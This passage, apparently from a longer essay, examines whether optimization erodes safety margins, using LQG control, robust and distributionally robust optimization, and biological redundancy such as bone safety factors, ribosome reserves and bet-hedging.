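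An optimizer keeps these margins, even though its objective doesn't include them, because using them up would raise a cost that the objective does include. They resemble the spare van that lets a firm service its other vehicles. Optimization therefore doesn't always push a system toward the edge of failure.

But the guarantee covers only some kinds of error. In the one-part machine, the controller with k at 2 has a phase margin of exactly 60 degrees and can tolerate a delay of 0.6 seconds. If the designer penalizes deviations heavily enough to raise k to 100, the phase margin rises to 89 degrees and the machine can tolerate a weaker motor. But the optimizer uses up most of the margin against a slow sensor. The tolerable delay falls to 0.016 seconds because the controller now reacts so fast that a quarter of a cycle takes only about that long.

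### How an estimator removes the guarantee

The regulator needs an exact measurement of every part of the machine, which real sensors seldom provide. Engineers therefore add an estimator, usually a Kalman filter. It uses a model to predict what the machine will do, then corrects the prediction with noisy measurements to produce the most accurate estimate possible under the assumed noise. The regulator acts on that estimate. Together, the regulator and estimator are called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller. For a linear machine with bell-curve noise, it is the best possible controller for the same kind of objective.

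After engineers had proved the regulator's margins, Doyle showed with a counterexample in 1978 that the combination has no guaranteed margins.

The machine in the example has two parts. Each deviation grows at a rate equal to its own size, and the second also feeds into the first. The controller can push only the second part and measure only the first. Random disturbances hit both equally. Let q be how heavily the objective penalizes deviations relative to effort, and σ how strong the disturbances are relative to the measurement noise. If the actual push is m times as strong as the estimator assumes, the machine can be stable only if

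m < 1 + 1/(d × f)

where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q).

When q and σ are both 1, the machine becomes unstable if the push is about 6 percent too strong. When both are 100, the limit is 0.7 percent, and when both are 10,000, it is about a hundredth of a percent. The margin against a push that is too weak also shrinks toward zero. If the regulator had exact measurements of both parts, the machine would stay stable however much stronger the push became, or if it lost up to half its strength.

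The regulator measures the result of each push and corrects it, even if the push was stronger than intended. The estimator has to infer the second part's movements from the first part's, using assumptions about the push. If those assumptions are slightly wrong, so is the estimate, and the controller responds to deviations that aren't there.

The objective is the same with and without the estimator, so it can't by itself explain the loss of the guarantee. With the estimator, the controller receives less information about the machine and relies more on its model. The shrinking margin as q rises fits the inevitability argument better, since a stronger demand for performance leaves less room for error, although engineers at the time often thought such a demand would make a design less sensitive.

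Doyle's example proves that an optimal controller can have an arbitrarily thin margin, but not that most do. He concluded that designers have to test the margins of each design. Thin margins can also occur without extreme demands. Even with q and σ close to zero, the controller in his example tolerates at most a 6.25 percent increase in gain.

### Getting the margin back

Doyle suggested designing the estimator for fictitious noise. In his example, this means designing it as if very strong disturbances entered only through the push. The estimator then relies less on its predictions and more on the measurements. As the assumed disturbances grow stronger, the margins approach those of the regulator with exact measurements. The same optimizer can therefore produce a much safer controller for the same machine, which shows that the thin margin came from the design.

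Better information may not be enough to protect margins. Replacing an accurate description of the noise with a deliberately false one made the fragile controller robust. The accurate description was incomplete because it treated the strength of the push as certain. The fictitious noise compensates for that omission indirectly. Robust control, which engineers developed partly in response to such failures, includes errors of this kind in the design problem itself.

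The safer controller scores worse on the original objective whenever the model is right. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found a similar trade-off in large networks with linear dynamics. Such networks can be robust to changes in their connections or efficient at tasks such as responding to signals and filtering noise, but no design is best at both. A designer can choose a compromise, as the risk-averse forester did.

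## What robust and distributionally robust optimization protect against

The controller in Doyle's 1978 example was fragile because it was designed as if an uncertain number were exact. Planning programs have the same flaw when they use a forecast or a measurement without allowing for error. The usual remedy is robust optimization, in which the planner states how wrong the data might be and the program looks for the best plan that works across that whole range.

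### How small errors break an optimal plan

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, measured how much data errors damage solutions to ordinary linear programs. They solved 90 programs from NETLIB, a library of test problems, then randomly changed the uncertain numbers by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 of the 90, the original optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than half the required amount.

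A plan can be this sensitive when it balances very large quantities against each other. One constraint in a program called PILOT4 requires a sum of terms to reach about 23.4. The terms contain coefficients such as 8.598819, which Ben-Tal and Nemirovski doubt anyone could know to more than three or four digits. In the worst case, errors of 0.01 percent in such coefficients leave the sum about 105 short. For errors that small to cause such a shortfall, the absolute values of the terms must add up to more than a million, even though the positive and negative terms almost cancel in the optimal plan.

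Their second example is an antenna made of 40 concentric rings. The designer chooses how much to amplify each ring's signal. The antenna should respond with a strength between 0.9 and 1 to signals from the intended directions, and the objective is to minimize its response to stray signals from elsewhere. The best design reduces the stray response to 0.018. Real amplifiers are never exact, and when Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas whose amplifications were off by up to 0.1 percent, the stray response was between 97 and 536.

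Cancellation explains this too. If one ring contributes 1,000 and another −999, the total is 1, but an error of 0.1 percent in the first ring doubles it. Keeping the amplifications small would have left a margin against manufacturing errors, but the objective didn't include their size and no constraint limited it. As premises 2 and 3 predict, the optimizer used up this unprotected margin to make the calculated stray response slightly lower.

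### Planning for a whole set of cases

The planner can instead specify an uncertainty set for the data. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, define the robust counterpart of a linear program as

minimize c·x, subject to Ax ≥ b for every (A, b) in U

where x is the plan, c·x is its cost, A and b are the data in the constraints, and U is the uncertainty set. The planner doesn't need to know how likely each case is.

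In the workshop, each unit takes an hour of crew time, so the ordinary plan makes 100 units and uses all 100 hours. Suppose a unit might take anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05 hours. The robust plan must stay within 100 hours even if every unit takes 1.05 hours, so it makes about 95.2 units. If each unit takes an hour as expected, this constraint leaves a buffer of about 4.8 hours.

When many numbers are uncertain, the simplest shape for the set is a box, in which every number can take its worst value at the same time. A. L. Soyster proposed a method of this kind in 1973, and it can be very cautious. An ellipsoid leaves out the corners of the box, where all the numbers are at their extremes together. If 100 independent errors could each take one hour of crew time, a box requires 100 spare hours. An ellipsoid that requires 30 keeps the chance of running out to about 1 percent, provided each error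 is as likely to help as to hurt.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski redesigned the antenna twice, once with each kind of uncertainty set, planning for errors of 0.1 percent both times. The table shows the stray response.

| Design | No errors | Errors up to 0.1% | Errors up to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.018 | 97 to 536 | 2,469 to 11,552 |
| Robust, ellipsoid | 0.065 | 0.065 to 0.066 | 0.066 to 0.071 |
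| Robust, box | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.108 to 0.115 |

The robust antennas look worse on paper, but nobody could have built the antenna with a stray response of 0.018.

Robustness sometimes worsens the objective very little. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also designed an arm of thin bars, fixed at one end, to hold a given load as rigidly as possible. A different load only a hundredth as large made the optimal arm give way 17 times as much as the planned load did. They then required the arm to withstand any load up to a tenth of the planned one as well. The new arm was only 0.24 percent less rigid under the planned load, and none of the smaller loads made it give way noticeably more than the planned load did. For the NETLIB programs, protection against errors of 0.1 percent never worsened the objective by more than 1 percent.

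These results favor the rival view. When the designers kept their objectives and added a requirement, the optimizer restored the margin, often with little loss in the original objectives.

### Budgeting for bad luck

Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, gave planners a dial between the ordinary plan and the box. Their budget of uncertainty, written Γ, is how many of the uncertain numbers in a constraint can take their worst values at once without breaking it. When Γ is zero, the plan has no protection, and when Γ covers every uncertain number, the result is the box. If more than Γ numbers go wrong, the plan may still work, because some errors will probably offset others. For n independent errors, each as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of breaking the constraint is at most

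exp(−Γ²/2n)

Bertsimas and Sim use a tighter bound to calculate how large Γ must be to keep the chance of violating a constraint below 1 percent. A constraint with 2,000 uncertain numbers needs a Γ of 105, or about 5 percent of them. One with 200 needs about 34, or 17 percent, and one with five needs all five. Protection therefore tends to worsen the objective less when there are many independent errors.

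Bertsimas and Sim tested this on a cargo problem. A planner chooses from 200 items to maximize the value of a cargo that can weigh at most 4,000, and each item's weight may be off by 10 percent. Ignoring the errors gives a cargo worth 5,592, and full protection reduces that value by 5.5 percent. A budget of about 37 reduces it by only 1.5 percent and keeps the chance of overloading below 0.6 percent. Reducing protection helped less in PILOT4. With errors of up to 2 percent, full protection worsened the objective by 7.1 percent, and weaker protection that allowed a 16 percent chance of breaking a constraint still worsened it by 6.5 percent. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain numbers, so errors are less likely to offset each other.

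These probabilities depend on the errors being independent. The cargo plan with a budget of 37 leaves room for about 100 units of extra weight. If a faulty scale made every item 10 percent heavier than its label, the hold would be overloaded by nearly 300 units. Bertsimas and Sim offer a version for errors with common causes, but the planner has to identify those causes first.

A larger protection budget can even remove a margin. In another of their examples, an investor chooses among 150 stocks, and the stocks with higher average returns are also riskier. With no protection, the investor puts everything into the riskiest stock. With a protection budget of 20, the investor spreads the money over all 150 stocks, the average return is 16.8 percent, and the worst of 10,000 simulated years returns 12.5 percent. But once the protection budget exceeds about 41, the investor puts everything into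 the safest stock. Diversification works because some stocks do well when others do badly, and a very pessimistic model allows for little of that.

The single-stock portfolio has a slightly better worst year in the simulations, at 12.7 percent. But if fraud, which the model leaves out, bankrupts that company, the investor with the large budget loses everything, while the investor with a budget of 20 loses only the roughly 4 percent held in that stock. The larger budget, chosen for more protection against the modeled risk, removed the diversification that would have limited this loss.

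### Guarding against the wrong probabilities

Robust optimization gives a rare case in the set as much weight as a common one. The older alternative, stochastic programming, minimizes the average loss under a known probability distribution, but it is vulnerable to the optimizer's curse when that distribution is wrong. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, survey a method that combines the two. The planner specifies an ambiguity set, a range of probability distributions, and the program minimizes the highest average loss that any of them would produce:

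minimize over x the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(x, Z)]

Here Z stands for the uncertain quantities, P for a distribution and 𝒫 for the ambiguity set.

Early versions included every distribution with a given mean and variance. Very different distributions can share both, so these sets contain possibilities that a planner with plenty of data could rule out. Many recent versions include every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the distribution of past records. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels.

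Suppose a warehouse has one stoppage a year, and in ten years of records seven stoppages lasted one day and three lasted five. A distribution in which one year in twenty has a 15-day stoppage instead of a five-day one is half a day from the recorded distribution in Wasserstein distance, because 5 percent of the probability has moved ten days. A Wasserstein ambiguity set can therefore include stoppages longer than any on record. A set built from KL divergence around the records can only change how often the recorded lengths occur.

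The planner also has to choose the radius, which is the largest distance allowed. If the set contains the true distribution, the true average loss can't exceed the worst case the program calculated. The radius should therefore be large enough that the set very likely contains the true distribution, and it can shrink as records accumulate. But under a bound that Li, Xu and Zhan (2024) use in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, it shrinks slowly when many quantities are uncertain. Halving the radius at the same level of confidence takes about four times as many records with two uncertain quantities, and about 1,000 times as many with ten.

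Planners could use a smaller radius and give up part of the guarantee. Kuhn and colleagues report that if the radius shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of records, the protection eventually becomes negligible compared with sampling error, while if it shrinks more slowly, the protection outweighs that error. They add that many statistical questions about the method remain open. The guarantee also assumes that the records are independent samples from the future distribution, an assumption that may fail after a supplier moves or a war starts.

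### A reserve that the radius doesn't change

Distributionally robust optimization does not necessarily increase the warehouse's reserve. At the earlier prices, a day's worth of stock costs $520 a year to hold, and each day without stock loses $2,000 in orders. Based on the ten years of records, the best reserve is five days, because the fifth day's stock saves an average of $600 a year in lost orders and a sixth day's would save nothing.

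If the ambiguity set includes every distribution within half a day of the records, with no limit on how long a stoppage can last, the worst average loss rises by $1,000 a year (half a day times $2,000), whatever the size of the reserve. Even if the managers hold 14 days of stock, the set includes a distribution in which one year in 500 has a 255-day stoppage, and distributions with rarer, longer stoppages bring the added loss arbitrarily close to $1,000. Extra stock doesn't reduce the added loss, so the optimizer still holds five days.

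This follows from a general formula that Kuhn and colleagues describe. For many problems, the worst average loss equals the ordinary average loss plus the radius times the highest rate at which the loss can grow as the data change. The method therefore favors plans with a lower rate. In the warehouse, the rate is $2,000 a day regardless of the size of the reserve.

Assuming that no stoppage can last more than 14 days changes the answer. The reserve then stays at five days until the radius reaches about 2.3 days, when it jumps to 14. Someone has to choose both the limit and the radius, and these choices affect the reserve more than the ten years of records do.

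Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that as the radius of a Wasserstein set grows without limit, the best portfolio divides the money equally among all the available assets. In Bertsimas and Sim's example, however, maximum protection put all the money in a single stock. Robustness was pushed to its maximum in both cases, and the form of the set determined whether the portfolio was diversified.

### Errors that the set leaves out

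A robust plan is guaranteed to work only for the cases in its uncertainty set. The workshop's plan for 95.2 units uses almost exactly 100 hours if each unit takes 1.05 hours, and it runs out of time if each takes 1.06. The optimizer has used every hour that the set doesn't protect to produce more units. A planner can enlarge the set, but only for quantities that the model contains.

Robust control allows for errors in the model of the machine, but it can leave the system vulnerable to other errors. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, examined errors in the controller's own coefficients, such as those an engineer might introduce by rounding. They gave examples in which vanishingly small changes to the coefficients of robust and optimal controllers made the whole system unstable. The designs had assumed that engineers would build the controllers exactly.

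Some of these figures were far too pessimistic. By Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure, a controller for an electromagnetic suspension could tolerate errors of only about 10⁻¹³ percent in its coefficients. Moreira and Basilio (2007) recalculated this result in *Fragility problem revisited*. The original measure compared the size of a disturbance with the size of the whole list of coefficients, and these ranged from about 1,500 to nearly 10¹⁸. The destabilizing disturbance was tiny compared with the largest coefficient, but it changed the smallest by 80 percent. If each coefficient can be off by the same percentage of its own value, the controller tolerates errors of up to 6.58 percent.

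Another of the controllers was fragile even by the corrected measure, tolerating errors of only 0.0377 percent in its coefficients. Its designers had optimized the gain margin against too strong a push, and the controller could tolerate a push 3.5 times as strong as planned. Optimization widened that margin but left almost none against errors in the coefficients. Moreira and Basilio blame badly chosen criteria and weights, not the optimization method. This supports the rival view, but the designers had already put robustness into the objective and still left out a margin that mattered.

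*Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* shows how such sensitivity can come from the optimum itself. The objective is to make vibrations in two masses joined by a spring die out as fast as possible. The system has six decay rates, and the slowest determines how long the vibration lasts. At the optimum, all six equal 0.77. They correspond to six coinciding roots of a polynomial, which are extremely sensitive to its coefficients. For example, changing the last coefficient of x⁶ = 0 by one millionth moves the roots by a tenth. Rounding the controller's coefficients to five digits left the system stable but lowered the slowest rate to 0.66, a loss of about 15 percent.

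Once engineers have noticed an omission, they can add it to the model. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (2025) defines the largest error in a controller's settings that leaves the system stable. That limit is hard to compute for machines with several inputs and outputs, so the paper develops ways to calculate a smaller error that is guaranteed to be safe. This deals with the errors that Keel and Bhattacharyya pointed out, but engineers had used robust controllers for years before anyone drew attention to those errors.

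### When protection extends beyond the set

The robust antennas were designed to tolerate errors of 0.1 percent, but errors twenty times larger barely affected them. To tolerate even the small errors, the optimizer had to give up the huge amplifications that cancel each other, and without those, larger errors also do little harm.

This is some evidence for the rival view, but the shock was a larger version of one the designers had anticipated. The complete failure of a ring would be an error of 100 percent, fifty times the largest they tested.

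A buffer meant for one kind of event also protects against others that draw on it. The workshop's 4.8 spare hours were meant for slow work, but they would also cover a worker leaving early, though not a faulty batch of parts. The portfolio with a budget of 20 survived a fraud because diversification helps against both ordinary bad years and the failure of one company. A planner who has several ways to meet a robust constraint could choose the one whose buffer has the most other uses. The optimizer won't do this by itself, since it picks whichever way gives the best objective value.

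### Limiting how fast losses grow

Perhaps a plan shouldn't have a sharp boundary between the cases it covers and those it doesn't. Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, replace the set with a target. The planner states an acceptable average cost, τ, somewhat above the lowest cost that the records allow. The program then finds the plan with the smallest k such that

E_P[cost] − τ ≤ k × d(P, P̂) for every distribution P

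where P̂ is the distribution of past records and d is a distance such as Wasserstein's. They call k the plan's fragility. If conditions turn out to differ from the records, the average cost can exceed the target only in proportion to the difference. A planner who finds it hard to choose a radius may find it easier to decide how much extra cost is acceptable.

This is close to the penalty that Bouchaud proposed for plans that cope poorly with disturbances, and it can preserve buffers that planning against a set would leave out. In the warehouse, holding five days of stock costs $2,600 a year if the future matches the records. Suppose the managers will accept $3,640, and no stoppage can last more than 14 days. Under robust satisficing, they would hold seven days of stock, which costs the full $3,640 and reduces the fragility from about $1,615 to $1,556 per day of distance. Under a distributionally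 robust plan with a radius of two days, they would still hold five.

The extra stock pays for itself only if stoppages of a week or more happen at least once every four years, and they may be rarer than that. Without a limit on how long a stoppage can last, the method gives no reason to hold the extra stock, because every reserve then has the same fragility of $2,000.

Long and colleagues tested the approach on portfolios and on a network that moves stock between locations, and it improved results on new data. In Li and colleagues' experiments, its advantage over simply optimizing for the records grew when there were few records or when conditions changed. It was also less sensitive to the chosen target than distributionally robust optimization was to the chosen radius. But *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives examples in which a satisficing plan is not the best robust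 plan for any size of uncertainty set.

The choice of distance still determines what counts as a disturbance. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) measures the gap between a forecast and what happens, and limits how fast the cost of each outcome can exceed the target as that gap grows. That suits a planner who worries more about a single bad forecast than a change in the long-run average. But both versions measure distance only in quantities the model contains. If the warehouse's model records how long deliveries stop, any unusually long stoppage counts as a disturbance, whatever its cause, but a fire that destroys the reserve doesn't.

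## Why evolved organisms keep redundancy

A robust plan protects only the margins that someone included in its model, and natural selection has no model. Variants that leave more descendants become more common, so selection behaves like an optimizer whose objective is the number of descendants. It has operated for billions of years, and spare tissue uses food that could have gone into offspring. If strong optimizers used up every margin, organisms should have almost nothing to spare.

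Hicks and Wang, in *Safety factors as a ‘design’ principle of animal form and function*, describe a 1906 lecture in which Samuel Meltzer argued that organs such as the heart can do far more than normal life requires. Several physiologists of the time thought nature was too economical to allow so much spare capacity.

### Bones stronger than they need to be

A structure's safety factor is the load that would break it divided by the largest load it has to bear. An elevator cable, the textbook example, must hold 12 times the weight of the full car, though the factor can be much lower for an elevator that carries only food. The zoologist Robert McNeill Alexander began applying the idea to animals in the early 1980s. Most mammals' shinbones have safety factors between 2 and 4, according to *Biomechanical limits of hopping in the hindlimbs of giant extinct kangaroos*, but those of large living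 kangaroos are lower. Tendons that store energy during running also have thin margins. Other parts of the body protect them, because muscles can pull with only limited force and joints usually stop moving before the tendons stretch dangerously far.

A stronger bone breaks less often but takes more energy to grow and move. Alexander notes that biologists have a theory of the best compromise but haven't used it quantitatively, because it is hard to express a broken leg in the same units as the energy used for growth and movement. As an invented example, suppose bone strength and the worst load in an animal's life both follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 20 percent of its average. With a safety factor (average strength divided by average worst load) of 1.5, about 8 percent of animals break a leg. With a factor of 2, it is 1.3 percent, and with a factor of 3, 0.08 percent. Raising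 the factor from 2 to 3 prevents broken legs in 12 of every 1,000 animals, while raising it from 3 to 4 takes as much extra bone and prevents them in fewer than one.

The objective protects spare bone strength, since an animal with a broken leg leaves fewer descendants, but it also penalizes excess. The physiologist Jared Diamond, who extended the idea of safety factors from bones to organs such as the intestine, pointed out that many capacities vary by 20 percent or less among wild animals of the same population. He inferred that selection acts strongly against capacities far above the average as well as those far below it.

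### Testing the oxygen pathway for slack

In 1981 Taylor and Weibel proposed a stricter hypothesis, symmorphosis, which holds that each part of a bodily system is just large enough for what the whole system has to do. The main test case is the pathway that carries oxygen from the lungs, through the heart and capillaries, to the mitochondria in muscle cells, which use it. Oxygen passes through every step in turn, so extra capacity at one step is useless if the others can't match it. In a linear program, that capacity would have a shadow price of zero. In an animal, maintaining it also takes food, so selection should favor animals without it.

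*Limits for oxygen and substrate transport in mammals* (Hoppeler and Weibel, 1998) reviews comparisons between athletic and sedentary animals of similar size: dogs and goats, ponies and calves, horses and steers. Per kilogram, the athletic species use about 2.5 times as much oxygen at full effort and have about 2.5 times the volume of mitochondria. Their capillaries have only 1.7 times the volume, and their hearts pump only 1.7 times as much blood per beat. But their blood contains about 1.5 times as many red cells, and 1.7 × 1.5 is roughly 2.5. Counting the red cells gives the hypothesis that capacity matches demand another way to fit the data, though the match is still close.

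The lungs don't fit this pattern. Their diffusing capacity, which measures how readily oxygen crosses from air to blood, is also 1.7 times as large in the athletic species, but here the difference in red cells doesn't close the gap. *Adaptive variation in the mammalian respiratory system* finds that the sedentary goats and calves use only a third of their diffusing capacity at full effort, while the athletic dogs and ponies use three quarters, which gives safety factors of 3 and 1.3. Goats can still reach their normal peak at high altitude, and Hoppeler and Weibel suggest that a reserve in the organ most exposed to the environment may help animals survive such conditions.

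Training enlarges the heart and adds capillaries and mitochondria, but it barely changes the lungs. An animal can therefore expand most of its oxygen pathway when demand rises, but it must already have enough lung capacity. Option value would favor a margin in the lungs, where capacity is hardest to add later.

Symmorphosis also defines slack as capacity beyond what an animal needs at full effort, when its metabolic rate is at least ten times its resting rate. A heart that exactly meets this peak demand leaves most of its capacity unused on an ordinary day. Most of the capacity that selection removed from the pathway would have been useless even in an emergency.

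### Protein that bacteria hold in reserve

In bacteria, biologists can measure both how much a reserve slows growth and what the reserve does. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* has more ribosomes, the structures that build a cell's proteins, than its growth requires, and when it grows slowly, as many as 80 percent are idle. In *Quantifying the benefit of a proteome reserve in fluctuating environments*, Mori, Schink and colleagues (2017) estimate that the surplus makes up about 7 percent of the cell's protein and lowers the highest possible growth rate from about 2.9 to about 2.5 per hour. If food never ran out, a strain without the surplus would outgrow the normal one by a factor of tens of thousands in a day.

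The reserve is useful when food returns after a famine. The idle ribosomes start working at once, so growth jumps before the cell builds new ones. Mori and colleagues moved bacteria from ten poorer diets to a rich one, and the jumps were reasonably close to what their model predicted from the bacteria's ribosome content. The table uses their formulas to show the factor by which mass increases during a feast for each of three strains that have barely been growing.

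| Reserve, as a share of protein | 1-hour feast | 3-hour feast | 6-hour feast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.6 | 175 | 730,000 |
| 7 percent (normal strain) | 2.6 | 247 | 420,000 |
| 15 percent | 3.0 | 124 | 49,000 |

For feasts longer than about an hour, the best reserve lowers the growth rate by about 1/*T* per hour, where *T* is the feast's length in hours. The best reserve therefore shrinks toward zero as feasts get longer. The normal strain's reserve lowers the growth rate by 0.43 per hour, which is best for a feast of about 2.3 hours. Food reaches the human large intestine in quantity for about that long after a meal.

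The match with mealtimes may be a coincidence, and Mori and colleagues didn't grow strains with other reserves to compare them. *Protein overabundance is driven by growth robustness* offers another reason for surplus protein. Cells vary by chance in how many copies of a protein they have, and a cell with too few copies of an essential one can't grow properly. Extra copies of a scarce protein use few resources, so this theory predicts the largest relative surpluses for the scarcest proteins, and measurements confirm it. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, selection favors a reserve despite the resources it uses because shortages reduce growth.

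### Why spare genes persist

A duplicate gene can take over if the original fails, but it is unclear what keeps the duplicate working. Selection removes a mutation only if it harms the organism, and a mutation that damages an unused backup does no harm. Li, Yuan and Zhang (2010), in *The Cellular Robustness by Genetic Redundancy in Budding Yeast*, note that theory therefore predicts that such backups are unstable, yet yeast often survives the loss of a duplicated gene.

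Martin Nowak and colleagues modeled genetic redundancy in 1997 and found several conditions under which both copies of a gene persist. One copy may work slightly better but mutate more often. The backup may have a second job, which keeps it intact. Or the original may sometimes fail as an organism develops, even though its DNA is sound.

A backup gene with no other job lasts only if organisms need it more often than mutation breaks it. Suppose the original gene fails during development in one individual in 10,000, and mutation disables the backup in one birth in a million. Individuals without a working backup then lose one offspring in 10,000, a hundred times the rate at which mutation creates such individuals, so selection keeps nearly all the backups intact. If the original failed in only one individual in 100 million, mutation would disable backups faster than selection could remove the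 broken copies.

Much of what looks like redundancy in organisms doesn't involve duplicate parts. The biologist Andreas Wagner distinguishes redundancy, in which parts with the same function replace one another, from distributed robustness, in which parts with different functions compensate for a loss. If a bridge closes, a second bridge beside it provides redundancy, while other roads and trains that absorb the traffic provide distributed robustness.

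Deleting any one of about 80 percent of yeast's genes didn't affect its survival or growth rate in several laboratory environments. *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks* attributes a small part of this resilience to duplicate genes and most of it to unrelated genes, although *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* notes that other researchers have challenged that conclusion. When later experiments exposed yeast to a wide range of chemical and environmental stresses, nearly every gene mattered for growth under at least one of them. Someone who had studied only well-fed yeast might have thought most of its genes were unnecessary, just as a planner might think a reserve is unnecessary because the records show no shortages.

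### Good years and bad years

Organisms can also protect themselves by giving up some growth in good times. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and one type of plant multiplies by 3 in good years and 0.1 in bad ones, while another multiplies by 1.5 and 0.8. The first type averages 1.55 a year and the second 1.15. But growth compounds, so over one good year and one bad year the first type multiplies by 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and the second by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The geometric means, or the steady yearly rates that would give the same result, are the square roots of these numbers, 0.55 and 1.10. After ten good years and ten bad ones, a million plants of the first type would shrink to six, while a million of the second would grow to 6.2 million.

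Biologists call the second type a bet-hedger. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, define this as a strategy that selection favors over a rival with higher average fitness because its fitness varies less. Long-run selection therefore penalizes variability even though its objective contains no explicit penalty. Maximizing the geometric mean of growth is the same as maximizing the average logarithm of growth, as the cautious investment fund did.

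Desert annuals hedge by keeping some seeds dormant even in good years. Suppose good and bad years are equally common, and a seed that sprouts produces 3 seeds in a good year and an average of 0.1 in a bad one, while a dormant seed has a 90 percent chance of surviving any year. If every seed sprouts, the population shrinks by 45 percent a year in the long run, and if none sprout, it shrinks by 10 percent. If 35 percent sprout each year, it grows by about 0.7 percent.

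These results depend on bad years hitting the whole population at once. If half the plants of the first type had good luck each year and half had bad luck, the type would grow by 55 percent a year. Bad years must also be frequent enough. In the first example, the bet-hedger has the higher geometric mean only if more than one year in four is bad, so selection favors the riskier type if bad years come once in ten. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* adds that a lineage's chance of surviving depends on how much its growth varies, since a run of bad years can wipe out a small population even if its long-run growth rate is good.

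### Margins that evolution has removed

Evolution also provides cases that fit the inevitability thesis better. Bacteria of the SAR11 group make up about a quarter of the cells in the ocean, and their genomes are only 1.4 to 1.6 million DNA letters long, about a third the length of *E. coli*'s. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* describes the streamlining hypothesis, which is that surplus genes use up scarce nutrients and that selection removes them efficiently in very large populations. In a small population, chance can outweigh a slight advantage. Population size is therefore a kind of optimization power, and SAR11's very large populations seem to have left it with less slack.

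But *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus with an unusually low effective population* finds that *Prochlorococcus*, another abundant ocean bacterium, lost genes when its effective population, the measure that matters for selection, was unusually small. This gene loss is hard to explain by efficient selection, although selection may have played a larger part in SAR11.

Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal (2011), in *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution*, studied very small genomes, mostly from bacteria that live inside other cells, where conditions are predictable. As these genomes shrank, selection tended to preserve the variety of gene families at the expense of the duplicates within them. Those duplicates serve as backups, and they had less to protect against in such conditions.

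Cave fish have lost their eyes, and biologists disagree about why. One explanation is that losing eyes saves the energy needed to build and maintain them. Moran, Softley and Warrant (2014), in *Eyeless Mexican Cavefish Save Energy by Eliminating the Circadian Rhythm in Metabolism*, found that one cave population uses 27 percent less energy than its surface relatives because it has no daily metabolic rhythm. This shows that losing a trait that is useless in the dark can save a lot of energy, but it doesn't measure how much energy eyes use. The other explanation is that mutations damaged the eyes and selection no longer removed the damage. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* supports this explanation for a cave fish that generates electric fields, which can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. A fish that can use this much energy to generate electric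 fields probably isn't short of food, yet it has also lost its eyes.

A laboratory experiment has kept *E. coli* on glucose for more than 50,000 generations, and the bacteria have lost some of their ability to live on other foods. After 20,000 generations, Cooper and Lenski attributed the losses to trade-offs, in which mutations that helped on glucose did harm elsewhere. Leiby and Marx (2014) tested the bacteria again after 50,000 generations, with a wider range of foods. *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* concludes that most of the losses came from mutations that made no difference on glucose. The bacteria had also gone without antibiotics, and *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports ten times as many cases of lower resistance as of higher resistance.

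Premise 2, that the optimizer converts a margin into something its objective counts, describes the trade-offs but not the decay. A margin that needs upkeep can also disappear without being converted into anything, as the workshop's spare parts would if they rusted.

### Three explanations for the redundancy that remains

Selection may be too weak an optimizer to remove the remaining redundancy. It has to work with whatever mutations occur, and it can't redesign a body from scratch. If this were the whole explanation, a stronger optimizer would remove the redundancy, as the inevitability thesis predicts. The explanation is plausible for margins that barely reduce fitness, such as an idle gene in a small population, but much less plausible for spare ribosomes, which slow *E. coli*'s fastest growth by about 15 percent. Mori and colleagues also cite long-term experiments in which *E. coli* on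 glucose grew faster after making less of the proteins used for swimming and for consuming other sugars. When conditions stay the same, selection can evidently remove reserves that slow growth.

The second explanation is that shocks are already part of what selection acts on, because organisms with too little margin leave fewer descendants. This supports the rival view and best fits the evidence on bones, dormant seeds and ribosomes. It also explains many of the losses, since eyes no longer helped survival in the dark and the ability to use other sugars no longer helped on a diet of glucose. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because populations also differ in size and mutation rate.

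Redundancy may also be a by-product. Diamond observed that a part with two functions may have excess capacity for one because the other requires it. Similarly, *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution* describes how mechanisms that protect organisms from their environment can also protect them from mutations. In both cases the margin remains because it comes with something useful, so an optimizer with more available actions might separate the two functions and use up the margin. Robustness to mutations can also weaken itself, because it hides the effects of harmful mutations and lets them accumulate.

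*Debunking the idea of biological optimisation* argues that evolution favors robustness over efficiency. That is too general, because bacteria in stable surroundings readily lose their duplicate genes. The balance between robustness and efficiency depends on how often organisms need the protection that redundancy provides.

### Shocks that come too seldom

Selection can protect a lineage only against shocks that have recurred often enough in its history. Suppose a margin reduces an organism's offspring by 1 percent, and one individual in a million is lean, meaning it lacks the margin. Without shocks, lean individuals would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. A shock that killed them every 100 generations would keep them rare. If the shock came only every 10,000 generations, almost the whole population would be lean before it arrived, much as the simulated hare forests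 lost their firebreaks between rare sparks.

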